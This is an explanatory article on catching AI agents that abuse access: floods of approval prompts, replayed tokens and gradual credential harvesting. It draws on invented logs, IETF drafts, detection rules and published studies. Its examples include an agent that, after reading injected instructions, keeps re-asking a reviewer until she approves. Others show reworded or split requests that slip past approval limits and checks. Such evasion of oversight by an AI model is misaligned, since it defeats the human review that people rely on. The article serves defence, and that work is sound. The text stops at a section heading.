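# Detecting approval fatigue, token replay and gradual credential harvesting by automated agents

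## How automated agents obtain access, and what the records show

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools and services. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, reconcile accounts and install new software. To do this work, an agent needs access to other computer systems, which it may get by presenting a token, reading a stored password or key, or asking a person for permission. Each of these steps leaves a line in a log. Attackers can abuse all three methods, and security teams look for the abuse in the logs, but it is difficult to detect because a patient attacker can use only steps that pass every access check.

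A credential is any secret that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, key or token. The agent access system is the set of services that identify an agent, issue its credentials, request approval from people and record what happened. An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one action or grant of access.

### One deployment and its log

The fictional log below involves a release agent, which deploys software for a company. An engineer, Lindqvist, asks it to put build 812 of the web shop into production, the environment that serves customers. A colleague, Moreno, reviews production changes. The sample records in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) have much the same structure. The paper is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical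 standards.

| Time | Agent | On behalf of | Token | Network address | Resource and action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07 | release/7f3a | Lindqvist | none yet | 192.0.2.14 | authorization server: identify agent | accepted |
| 10:02:08 | release/7f3a | Lindqvist | at-101, rt-55 | 192.0.2.14 | authorization server: issue access and refresh tokens | issued |
| 10:02:31 | release/7f3a | Lindqvist | at-101 | 192.0.2.14 | secret store: read web-shop signing key | allowed |
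| 10:03:02 | release/7f3a | Lindqvist | at-101 | 192.0.2.14 | approval service: ask Moreno to allow build 812 | sent |
| 10:05:40 | release/7f3a | Lindqvist | at-101 | 192.0.2.60 | approval service: answer from Moreno's device | approved |
| 10:05:41 | release/7f3a | Lindqvist | at-102 | 192.0.2.14 | authorization server: issue token for this deployment | issued |
| 10:05:44 | release/7f3a | Lindqvist | at-102 | 192.0.2.14 | deployment service: put build 812 into production | allowed |

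Every line also carries the label run-88, a correlation identifier that investigators can use to join the lines different services wrote about one task.

Shortly before 10:02, Lindqvist signed in through a browser and authorized the agent to act for him. The authorization server, which issues tokens, then gave the agent a code. The agent exchanged this code for tokens, proving its identity with a short-lived credential cryptographically tied to its identifier. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft that applies OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access, to agents. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and is continuing it under another name, so its details may still change.

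The access token, at-101, gives access to other services for a short time. It contains the agent's identifier, Lindqvist's identifier and the permissions that go with them. The refresh token, rt-55, lasts longer, and the agent exchanges it for new access tokens so that Lindqvist does not have to sign in again. In this example at-101 is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. A sender-constrained token works only together with a private key that the client holds. Under the draft, the language model must not have access to any of these credentials. The software around the model presents them, so that hostile text in a web page or a ticket cannot make the model reveal them.

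Moreno took a little over two and a half minutes to answer. Her answer led the authorization server to issue at-102. This step matters because Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization unless the agent ties it to a grant from the authorization server.

### Three patterns of abuse

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval prompts accumulate, whether or not an attacker causes it. An attacker can bring it on with a prompt flood, an unusually large or persistent series of approval prompts to one reviewer. Here the release agent, after reading a document with hostile instructions in it, keeps asking Moreno for the same thing:

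| Sent | Request to Moreno | Answer | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10:02 | change payment settings | refused | 70 s |
| 14:11:20 | change payment settings | refused | 22 s |
| 14:11:50 | change payment settings | refused | 9 s |
| 14:12:04 | change payment settings | approved | 2 s |

The approval at 14:12 is valid. Moreno has the authority to give it, and the authorization server will issue a token based on it. The two seconds look suspicious only because of the refusals before them, but she may have been quick because she knew the request well by then. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no record can establish what an approver understood.

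Token replay is the use of a valid token by a party, or in a context, for which the authorization server did not issue it:

| Time | Agent | Token | Network address | Resource and action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:31 | release/7f3a | at-101 | 192.0.2.14 | secret store: read web-shop signing key | allowed |
| 10:02:49 | release/7f3a | at-101 | 203.0.113.77 | code repository: copy web-shop source | allowed |

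Someone has copied token at-101 and used it from elsewhere. The agent column still shows release/7f3a because the repository takes the name from the token. The token is genuine, unexpired and valid for the repository, so a service that checks only those points will accept it. Kolhe (2026), who works for the identity vendor Okta, describes a large real case in *AI Security*. Salesloft Drift links a chat agent to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, Google and elsewhere. Attackers stole the tokens for those links and began using them in August 2025, exposing more than 700 organisations. Many of the tokens were months old, but all the services involved accepted them, and the activity resembled ordinary automation.

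Progressive credential harvesting is the gradual collection of credentials in steps that each look routine. The next extract leaves out the release agent's usual reads and keeps only the secrets that it had never read before:

| Day and time | Agent | Task | Resource and action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:14 | release/7f3a | run-91 | secret store: read test-database password | allowed |
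| Thursday 16:02 | release/c20e | run-117 | secret store: read payment-gateway key | allowed |
| following Wednesday 11:37 | release/58bd | run-164 | secret store: read backup-storage key | allowed |

The company gave the release agent permission to read all three credentials because some deployments need them. A security team should worry about the set that has built up by the second Wednesday, across three tasks and three copies of the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the general point that agents' authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single action is harmful.

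Each of these extracts could also have an innocent explanation. A busy release night produces many prompts, a move to another data centre changes the network address, and a new duty requires new secrets. A look-alike is legitimate activity whose records resemble those of an attack.

### Detectors, rules and preventive controls

An anomaly detector compares activity with a baseline, a record or model of what is normal for an identity, group or time of day. It turns the difference into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

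A small invented example shows the steps. Suppose that over the past 60 working days the release agent read on average μ = 3 different secrets a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of σ = 1. A simple score for a day with x secrets is

z = (x − μ) / σ.

With the threshold at 4, a day with nine secrets scores 6 and raises an alert. In the harvesting extract, each new secret adds one to an ordinary day's count, so those days have x = 4 and z = 1, and the same detector raises no alert. It works better when it counts, over a fortnight, the secrets that the agent had never read before. If that count is usually about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then three new secrets score (3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5, which is above the threshold. The formula and threshold are the same in both cases, so whether the detector caught this attack depended on what it counted and over what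 period.

Real detectors use richer models than this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists quantities that monitoring can compare with a learned baseline: the order of tool calls, their arguments, the resources an agent reaches and the shape of its delegation chains. Someone must still set the threshold for an alert, whatever the model. A lower threshold improves recall, the share of real attacks that the detector finds, but produces more false positives, or alerts on legitimate activity. The limit is the alert budget, the number of false positives a security team has time to read each day. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate can use up this budget.

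A fixed rule, such as alerting when one reviewer receives more than ten prompts in an hour, needs no baseline. It treats every reviewer alike, works from the first day and is easy to explain. But if reviewers at a company normally receive fifteen prompts an hour on release nights, the rule will trigger an alert every release night.

Detectors and rules of this kind don't stop the event itself, as a preventive control would. If at-101 were a sender-constrained token, the repository would reject the request from 203.0.113.77 unless the thief also had the private key. Some measures both prevent and detect misuse. For example, an authorization server that replaces a refresh token at each use can refuse the old one and treat its reappearance as a sign of theft. Alerts can also trigger preventive action. Kasselman and colleagues describe a service that broadcasts warnings such as "token replay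 suspected" to other systems, which then end sessions, discard stored tokens or reduce privileges.

### Why agents are hard to baseline

A traditional service account is a login used by software, such as a nightly backup, and it does the same few things at the same hours. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes such identities as typically predictable and constrained. People are less regular, but an employee keeps one account for years and works at human speed. A detector can rely on few of these patterns when it monitors agents.

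Many agents exist only briefly. Huang and colleagues imagine a shop that starts thousands of personal shopping assistants, each of which may last a few minutes. They want a separate identifier for each copy, including copies of copies and the sub-agents that an agent starts for part of its task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends identifiers for individual copies, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. These identifiers are useful in an investigation, but they make it hard to establish a baseline because a copy that is four minutes old has no history. Pooling all copies under the name "release" provides that history, but one misbehaving copy may go unnoticed among hundreds of normal ones. Detecting the harvesting in the extract requires the pooled name, since no copy there reads more than one new secret. Logs should therefore record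 both the pooled name and each copy's identifier.

Shared identities cause a different problem. When an agent works with a person's credential, its actions are indistinguishable from that person's in every downstream log, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026). Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, a vendor's study of its customers' agents, finds that agents on employees' own computers routinely work this way, and that they make up 68.6% of the agents in its data. Lindqvist's baseline then combines his own activity with that of a program that runs through his files at night. This mixture varies more, so σ in the formula above grows and the same odd day gets a lower score.

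Speed is a less reliable sign of suspicious activity for agents than for people. Forty secret reads in one second would be alarming from Lindqvist, but the release agent may produce them by running a loop in a legitimate script. Agents also go through tokens quickly, and Huang and colleagues warn that the volume of authentication events and short-lived tokens can overwhelm systems designed for human users.

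According to Token Security, a local agent's purpose changes with every prompt. The release agent might deploy the shop on Tuesday, then be asked on Wednesday to find out why backups fail, which takes it to systems it has never touched. That activity is unusual for the agent but consistent with its instructions. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, argues that companies should turn an agent's intended purpose into concrete limits on which systems it may touch and which actions it may take, and define what happens when a request falls outside them. This helps with agents that have a stable job, but much less with a general assistant, which needs wide limits to be useful at all.

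Tracking an agent's behaviour across sessions requires a baseline that persists between them. Chu, who reviewed the research up to April 2026, finds that current agent deployment frameworks do not maintain one. A company that wants such a baseline has to build it from the logs of the surrounding services.

### When the records do not join up

The log of the build 812 deployment was easy to follow because it recorded the agent, the person, the token and the task together, which many real logs do not do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) observes that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it. The paper proposes a token that names both the person and the agent. The common JSON Web Token format already has a suitable field for this, called "act" (for "actor"). The service that checks the token can then write both names into its log.

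A missing link between records affects each pattern differently. Without a stable name for the agent, the three reads in the harvesting extract look unrelated. Without a token identifier, an analyst cannot tell that the requests from 203.0.113.77 and 192.0.2.14 used the same token. Without a link between prompt and action, an analyst can find Moreno's two-second approval but not the action it allowed.

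The IETF draft does not fully close these gaps. Kasselman and colleagues set out a minimum for audit records: the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action and the decision, the time with a correlation identifier, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause. The list omits token identifiers and network addresses. A separate passage on privacy recommends that services log token identifiers or hashes (short fingerprints) instead of whole tokens, and under the draft, monitoring should detect replay. But a log that met only the minimum would show the two uses of at-101 as ordinary requests by one agent. The list also omits the reviewer, unless that is the person the agent acts for. Zhao points out a further omission, the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

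Zhao illustrates the consequences with made-up records. A firm's document agent sends emails, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, through a grant at the authorization server, before it goes out. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway are separate systems that each keep records. For one email, all three agree, with the approval at 10:02:11 and the delivery four seconds later to the same recipient with the same attachment. Another email has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the authorization server's complete log contains no grant for it, so it broke the policy. For a different email, the agent's record lacks the correlation identifier and names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao classes this email as undecidable, however many other events the firm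 has logged, because nobody can show whether a person approved it.

Similar gaps occur between agents. Apelblat describes to Help Net Security a support service in which one agent reads incoming tickets and passes tasks to another that can reset passwords. A ticket asks for a reset on an administrator's account. The first agent extracts the account number and passes it to the second, which resets the password, and nothing checks whether the sender has a right to that account. Security staff may have logs of every step, but without the original ticket, the handover and the intended task, they have only a series of "technically valid events". Ordinary monitoring products for agents do not necessarily fill this gap. *Auditable Agents* (2026) finds that they address neither the attribution of responsibility nor the integrity of the evidence.

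Integrity matters because an attacker who controls an agent may also control the agent's own log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want each service to record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports, and to pass a common trace identifier along with each request. They acknowledge that this identifier, which lets an analyst follow an agent from service to service, also lets others follow the person behind it. They suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to link the records, but a detector does need to link them to find harvesting across several services.

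The law is unlikely to specify which fields a log must contain. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and from August 2028 for another. But Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### How agents hold their credentials today

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell protection for agents, so they deserve some caution. Token Security reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots, meaning chatbots with access to company systems, have never been used since their creation but still have active access. It also reports that 51% of these chatbots' external actions rely on hard-coded credentials, which are keys written into the configuration, instead of OAuth. The company does not state its sample size, and its customers may well differ from other firms. In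 his interview with Help Net Security, Apelblat attributes the hard-coded keys mostly to convenience, since a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working and the business users who build these chatbots seldom know OAuth.

If the figures are even roughly right, they point to two detection problems, and hard-coded keys are the worse one. A chatbot that nobody has used has no baseline, but its first activity is conspicuous, and a fixed rule on long-idle credentials can catch it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys, such as hard-coded ones, an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity, are usually long-lived and are hard to replace. A service that receives one can log which key was used but can't tell from it which agent sent the request, or on whose behalf.

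Credential sharing seems to be common too. *69% of enterprises deploy AI agents with shared credentials* (2026), a short summary of a VentureBeat survey, adds that only 32% of enterprises give each agent its own narrowly limited identity. A January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, with 418 responses from IT and security staff, puts the share of enterprises with unknown agents in their systems at 82%. Token Security paid for that survey and helped write its questions, so it is weak corroboration of the company's own data. The exact percentages are doubtful, but an agent that the enterprise does not know about has no baseline of its own, and its actions will appear in the logs under some other name.

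## Detecting floods of approval prompts and careless approvals

The prompt flood against Moreno adapts an older attack on phone logins. Many companies require employees to confirm password logins on a phone, a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA). An attacker with a stolen password still needs that confirmation, but each login attempt sends the owner a new prompt. Haag (2022), writing for the security company Splunk, describes attackers who run a script that keeps trying to log in, day and night, to wear the owner down. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists this method as T1621, Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation.

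Uber described one such case in September 2022. An attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password kept trying to log in to the contractor's account. The confirmation prompts kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one. The resulting login was valid, like Moreno's approval at 14:12. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts and, through them, several internal tools.

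### Two rules for login prompts

Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, publishes detection rules that customers can install. Two of them use login records from Okta's identity service. *Potentially Successful MFA Bombing via Push Notifications* (2022) detects a flood that has worked by raising an alert when three refused prompts are followed by a successful login to the same account, all within ten minutes. An older version, *Potential Abuse of Repeated MFA Push Notifications*, required only two refusals, but the copy last updated in December 2024 requires three.

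Elastic's rule *Potential Okta MFA Bombing via Push Notifications* detects a flood of prompts that is still under way. It alerts on five refusals within ten minutes, and a successful login before the fifth refusal cancels the count. The rule's guide still describes two refusals followed by a login, so a security team should take the threshold from the query instead.

| Events within ten minutes | Three-refusal rule | Five-refusal rule |
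|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals, then a login | no alert | no alert |
| 3 refusals, then a login | alert | no alert |
| 5 refusals, no login | no alert | alert |
| 5 refusals, then a login | alert | alert |
| 3 refusals, a login, 2 more refusals | alert | no alert |

Neither rule needs a baseline, but an attacker can evade both by spacing out the prompts. At equal intervals, three refusals and a login fit into ten minutes only if they are at most 3 minutes 20 seconds apart, and five refusals only if they are at most 2 minutes 30 seconds apart. One prompt every four minutes therefore triggers neither rule, although the victim receives 15 an hour. The three-refusal rule also counts only explicit refusals, so it misses a victim who ignores the prompts for a while and then accepts one.

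Elastic rates both alerts as high severity. In its guide, Elastic advises analysts to ask the user about the prompts, check where the login came from and look for the same pattern in other accounts. The guide also lists innocent causes. People set off prompts by accident, or refuse one by mistake and approve the next, and a faulty MFA system can record false refusals. Raising the threshold from two refusals to three should reduce these false alarms, but the rule now misses victims who give in after two. Elastic gives no measured recall or false-positive rate for either rule.

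### Signals in the requests

The three-refusal rule also works for agents with few changes. If Moreno's company applied it to the approval service's log and grouped events by reviewer, it would detect the flood of prompts sent to her, since her three refusals and one approval came within 54 seconds. The five-refusal rule would raise no alert because she approved after only three refusals.

But agents' prompts differ from login prompts. An employee who gets a login prompt without signing in knows something is wrong, whereas Moreno expects requests from the release agent. Login prompts are also always for the same action, while agents request approval for many different ones, so a detector has to compare the contents of the requests. Some login checks don't work for agents at all. One of the Splunk detections Haag lists looks for a mismatch between the source of a prompt and the source of the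 answer, but an agent and its reviewer normally use different machines, as they did for build 812, so a mismatch isn't evidence of an attack.

The simplest signal on the request side is the rate of prompts per reviewer. A detector should count prompts from all agents together, because ten agents sending four prompts an hour each can exhaust a reviewer as easily as one agent sending forty. The rate is weak evidence by itself, since a busy release night also raises it.

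Repeating a request after a refusal is stronger evidence. To find repeats, the detector stores each refused request's action, resource and details, such as the amount or recipient, and looks for later requests that match. It should search by task as well as by reviewer. Otherwise, after Moreno refused a request, the agent could get one of her colleagues to approve it, and the log would show one refusal and one approval by different people. Some repeats are legitimate. If Moreno refuses build 812 because a test is missing, the agent should run the test and ask again. The detector can check whether anything relevant changed between the refusal and the new request.

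Rewording defeats an exact match, so the detector also needs a way to find near-duplicates. One common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two texts together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

"Change payment settings for the web shop" and "update payment settings for the web shop" share six of their eight distinct words, so J = 0.75. "Change payment settings for the test shop" also scores 0.75 against the first, although changing a test shop may be harmless. The measure weights every word equally, but a reviewer would care mostly about the change from "web" to "test".

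Comparing the action and the resource avoids this problem where the request states them in separate fields, but shell commands often don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter on command text had failed because it ignored what the commands would do. An agent barred from deleting a file with one command can use another command or a line of Python instead. A near-duplicate detector that reads only command text has the same weakness, so it will treat a refused deletion and its reworded repeat as unrelated unless it can determine which files each would remove.

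An agent can also split one large request into small ones. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve refunds above €1,000, and a support agent asks an ordinary reviewer for six refunds of €190 to the same customer in one afternoon. Each request is below the limit, but the total is €1,140. A detector can catch this by keeping a running total for each recipient across all copies of the agent. For permissions, it can compare all the rights reviewers have granted so far with what a single request could have obtained. The refunds may be legitimate, for example if the customer returned six items, but a manager should have seen the requests together.

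### Signals in the answers

On the reviewer's side, the plainest signal is the time taken to decide. Reading speed gives a rough lower limit for a careful decision. At 240 words a minute, a prompt of 60 words takes

60 / 240 = 0.25 minutes = 15 seconds

to read. A reviewer who approves it after 3 seconds has had time for about 12 words. One such approval means little, but a run of ten, on prompts with different texts, suggests that the reviewer didn't read them. A detector can divide the decision time by the expected reading time, which gives 3 / 15 = 0.2 here, and raise an alert when the ratio stays below 0.3 for ten approvals in a row. Both numbers are choices that a company would have to test on its own records.

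Fast approvals are legitimate when the reviewer already knows what the prompt contains. If 54 of the prompt's 60 words come from a template that Moreno sees every day, she has only six new words to read, which takes 1.5 seconds. She may also have discussed the deployment with Lindqvist, or read the code in another window before the prompt arrived. The detector can account for templates by counting only the new words in each prompt. For the other cases, it would need records of what the reviewer opened beforehand, which an approval service may not have.

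The approval service should also record when the prompt appeared on Moreno's screen, so that decision time can be measured from that moment. The times in her log run from when the agent sent the request. If she had been in a meeting for ten minutes and then approved the request two seconds after opening it, the log would show a ten-minute decision and the detector would classify it as careful.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's logs, including attacks in which a person approves a sensitive operation seconds after the request and a change to a running job follows. The evidence is split between the approval log and the log of the system that runs the jobs. To detect these attacks, Canale tested a fixed rule and a baseline that flags approval times far from their usual mean. The simulation also included legitimate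 incident response, in which engineers request approvals and use emergency access to repair a fault.

Canale pools the results for eight attack types, including fast approvals, that leave traces in more than one layer of the company's systems. The full set of fixed rules found 85% of these attacks and the full set of baselines found 64%. But across the whole simulation, the fixed rules raised 4,640 false positives a day and the baselines 317, both far above Canale's assumed budget of ten alerts a day. The pooled figures don't show how well either set detected fast approvals alone, but they suggest that approval time is more useful as one piece of evidence among several than as an alert of its own.

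Approval streaks are another reviewer-side signal, and their meaning depends on how often reviewers normally approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% earlier in the year. If a careful reviewer approves 97% of prompts and each decision is independent of the last, the chance that any given 50 prompts all receive approval is

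0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

An alert on 50 straight approvals would therefore often flag careful reviewers. If reviewers approve only 40% of requests, the chance of ten straight approvals is about 0.4¹⁰, or one in ten thousand, so such a streak is worth investigating. Real decisions are not independent, since one task tends to produce a series of similar requests, so even thresholds based on approval rates will give more false positives than this calculation predicts.

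If reviewers write comments with their decisions, a detector can also track the number and length of those comments over weeks or months. This signal is too slow to catch a flood of prompts, but it may show a gradual decline in scrutiny when no attacker is involved.

### Habituation or justified trust

The largest dataset on such a decline comes from software projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a person normally reviews before it is added. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews done over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. They divided the reviews into ten equal groups, or deciles, by how many the reviewer had already done.

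| Measure | First decile | Tenth decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

A separate comparison split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half, about half the rise between the first and tenth deciles. This smaller estimate is safer to rely on because the same people contribute to both halves, whereas the people with the longest histories may dominate the last deciles. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

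Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The typical size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so shorter pull requests don't explain the rise. In statistical models of individual reviewers, the rise was associated much more with their experience than with the date. The reviewers were also not becoming more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

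These checks leave two main explanations. The reviewers may have fallen into a habit of approving, or they may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. The paper favours habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.556). It argues that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before.

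That argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments usually depends on how many faults there are as well as how hard the reviewer looks for them. If the agents made fewer mistakes, an equally careful reviewer would write fewer comments and approve more changes, which would produce the same correlation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the year. Counting defects found after approval would help distinguish habit from better code. If defects per approved change rose while comments fell, habit would be the better explanation.

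Review times don't show whether approvals were careless either. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but this could still be consistent with hasty approval because the wait is measured from the opening of the pull request and includes time spent in a queue. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer backlogs and spent less of the time reading, though their data cannot separate the two.

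### A test with planted commands

A more direct test is to show reviewers a request they should certainly refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to work with its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

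Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts. The quality of the agent's work can't explain this fall, because the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared. Some of the fall could come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

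Testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even before many prompts had accumulated, so approval fatigue accounts for only part of the failure. If the figures hold elsewhere, eliminating fatigue would still leave reviewers catching only about one dangerous command in six. They may not, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automated check.

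Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from disagreement about how to do a job, which seldom arises over a single command. But the gap also fits the idea that people examine a few meaningful decisions more closely than a long series of small ones.

### Approvals that careful reading would not improve

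Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 coding tools, give some idea of how often human review fails. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to make a decision, with some reports in both groups. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168, so user review was the least common of the three causes.

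The study can't show how often agents cause damage, because people mostly report things that went wrong and rarely report prompts that led them to stop an agent in time. It is more useful for showing how approvals fail. In one case, an agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine way to install software written in Python. A user can read that command in under a second, and reading it for a minute would reveal nothing about the code in the file. A detector based on decision time would classify a slow approval of this prompt as careful, even though the reviewer still didn't know what the command would do.

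Monitoring approvals also misses the 80 cases in which the agent acted without asking. When a user has turned the prompts off, there are no answers to record, so no fast approvals or streaks appear. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Others allow a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

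Zhong and colleagues describe tools that run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with access to only some files. When a legitimate command fails there, the tool asks whether to run it again without the restrictions, and after enough of these requests some users disable the sandbox entirely. A change like this is a better signal of approval fatigue than any single answer to a prompt. A reviewer who receives 40 prompts in an hour and then switches to automatic approval has in effect approved every later request. The approval service should log the change as an approval event, along with the prompts that came before it.

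### Responses and their costs

Capping the number of prompts stops a flood without requiring any judgement about the reviewer. Anthropic applies a related cap to its automated check, which it calls auto mode. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool stops relying on it and asks the user. If no user is present, the program ends. The cap prevents an agent from trying variations until one gets through, but it also passes the most disputed requests to a person, and in Anthropic's test people missed most of the dangerous commands. A person might look harder at a rare request that arrives after several blocks than at the fiftieth routine prompt, but the test did not examine that.

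If the company caps the number of prompts each person receives, it must decide what happens to requests above the limit. If they wait, legitimate work is delayed, and an attacker who controls one agent can use up Moreno's allowance and delay every other agent that needs her approval. Separate limits for each agent reduce this problem, but they let a group of agents flood her together. If the company approved the excess automatically, an attacker could get requests through by flooding her with prompts.

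A cooling-off period after a refusal is more selective. Suppose the approval service rejects any repeat of a refused request for 30 minutes unless something relevant has changed. Moreno would then have received only the 14:10:02 request to change the payment settings, and the service would have rejected the three repeats. It would also delay legitimate repeats, such as one sent after she had refused by mistake, so she needs a way to withdraw her refusal. The service must also recognise repeats, which is harder when they are reworded.

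Grouping requests reduces the number of decisions, so a reviewer gets one list at the end instead of 40 prompts to change 40 files. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has seen their combined effect and accepts or rejects them. It still prompts the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because disclosing a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the 99% success rate of the ordinary setup with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the harmful changes were still held for the user's review.

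A user can still easily miss one bad change in a final list of 40 and accept them all with a single careless click. Grouping also doesn't help with actions that take effect immediately outside the file system, such as a payment or an email. The company can group requests for these actions only by delaying the work.

Requiring a second reviewer helps only if the extra work doesn't make both people less careful. Two tired reviewers who each catch 5% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's test, and who decide independently would together catch

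1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%, against 17% for one fresh reviewer. They may do worse still if each assumes that the other has read the request. It makes more sense to reserve the second reviewer for a small number of dangerous actions, where the additional prompts are few.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too much of an agent's work, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Rotation spreads the load but gives some requests to people who know the system less well and will be slower for good reason. It also shortens each reviewer's history with an agent, so a detector has less to compare new decisions with. Yu and colleagues also propose showing reviewers their approval trend beside the defects later found in what they approved. This takes little of the reviewer's time and provides the measure of quality that their study lacked.

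A company can also hand routine decisions to software. In auto mode, a separate model checks each action that the ordinary permission rules have not already settled. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it towards allowing a dangerous step. It blocked 89% of the planted commands that Anthropic's testers faced. In earlier tests it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. A history of harmless approvals could therefore mislead an automated reviewer as well as a human one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

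All these measures become harder to apply if the detector responds with another prompt. Suppose Moreno answers 100 prompts a day, 60 of them in under five seconds, and the company asks her to confirm every approval that fast. She now has up to 160 prompts, and if she clicks through the confirmations as well, the detector records more evidence of carelessness, which can trigger still more prompts. It is better to respond to a suspicious run of approvals without prompting her again. The system can delay the action, issue a token with fewer permissions or send the request to someone who has had fewer prompts that day. The company can also let reversible actions proceed and check a sample afterwards. Delays slow the work and later checks take an analyst's time, so the company still has to choose which approvals justify them.

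## Detecting reused tokens

Once Moreno has approved a deployment, the authorization server issues a token. The agent, or anyone who copies the token, can then use it without further approval until it expires. Some token protocols help security teams find a copy by making it clash with the original or fail when anyone but the agent presents it. With other protocols, a detector can compare the circumstances of each use, such as the network address and the kind of request, with those of earlier uses.

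### Why a copied token passes every check

The code repository accepted at-101 from 203.0.113.77 because it checked only the token, not the sender, so an exact copy passed just as the original would.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. Authorization is optional in MCP, but clients that support it must send a bearer token with every request under the current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), attackers can steal tokens from a client's storage or from a server's cache or logs, then use them to make requests that appear legitimate.

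The MCP rules limit where a stolen token works. The client must name the service it wants a token for, and each service must reject tokens meant for another. If the authorization server had issued at-101 for the secret store alone, the repository would have refused it, and that refusal would have been worth an alert. The thief could still have used the token at the secret store. The main drawback of this restriction is that the release agent would have needed a separate token for each service.

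Replay is hard to find in any single log. The secret store received token at-101 only from 192.0.2.14, and the repository received it only from 203.0.113.77, so neither service recorded a change of address. Many services also check tokens locally without contacting the authorization server, so that server may have no record of either request. A detector has to combine the services' logs and match entries by the token's identifier or hash.

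### Refresh tokens that work only once

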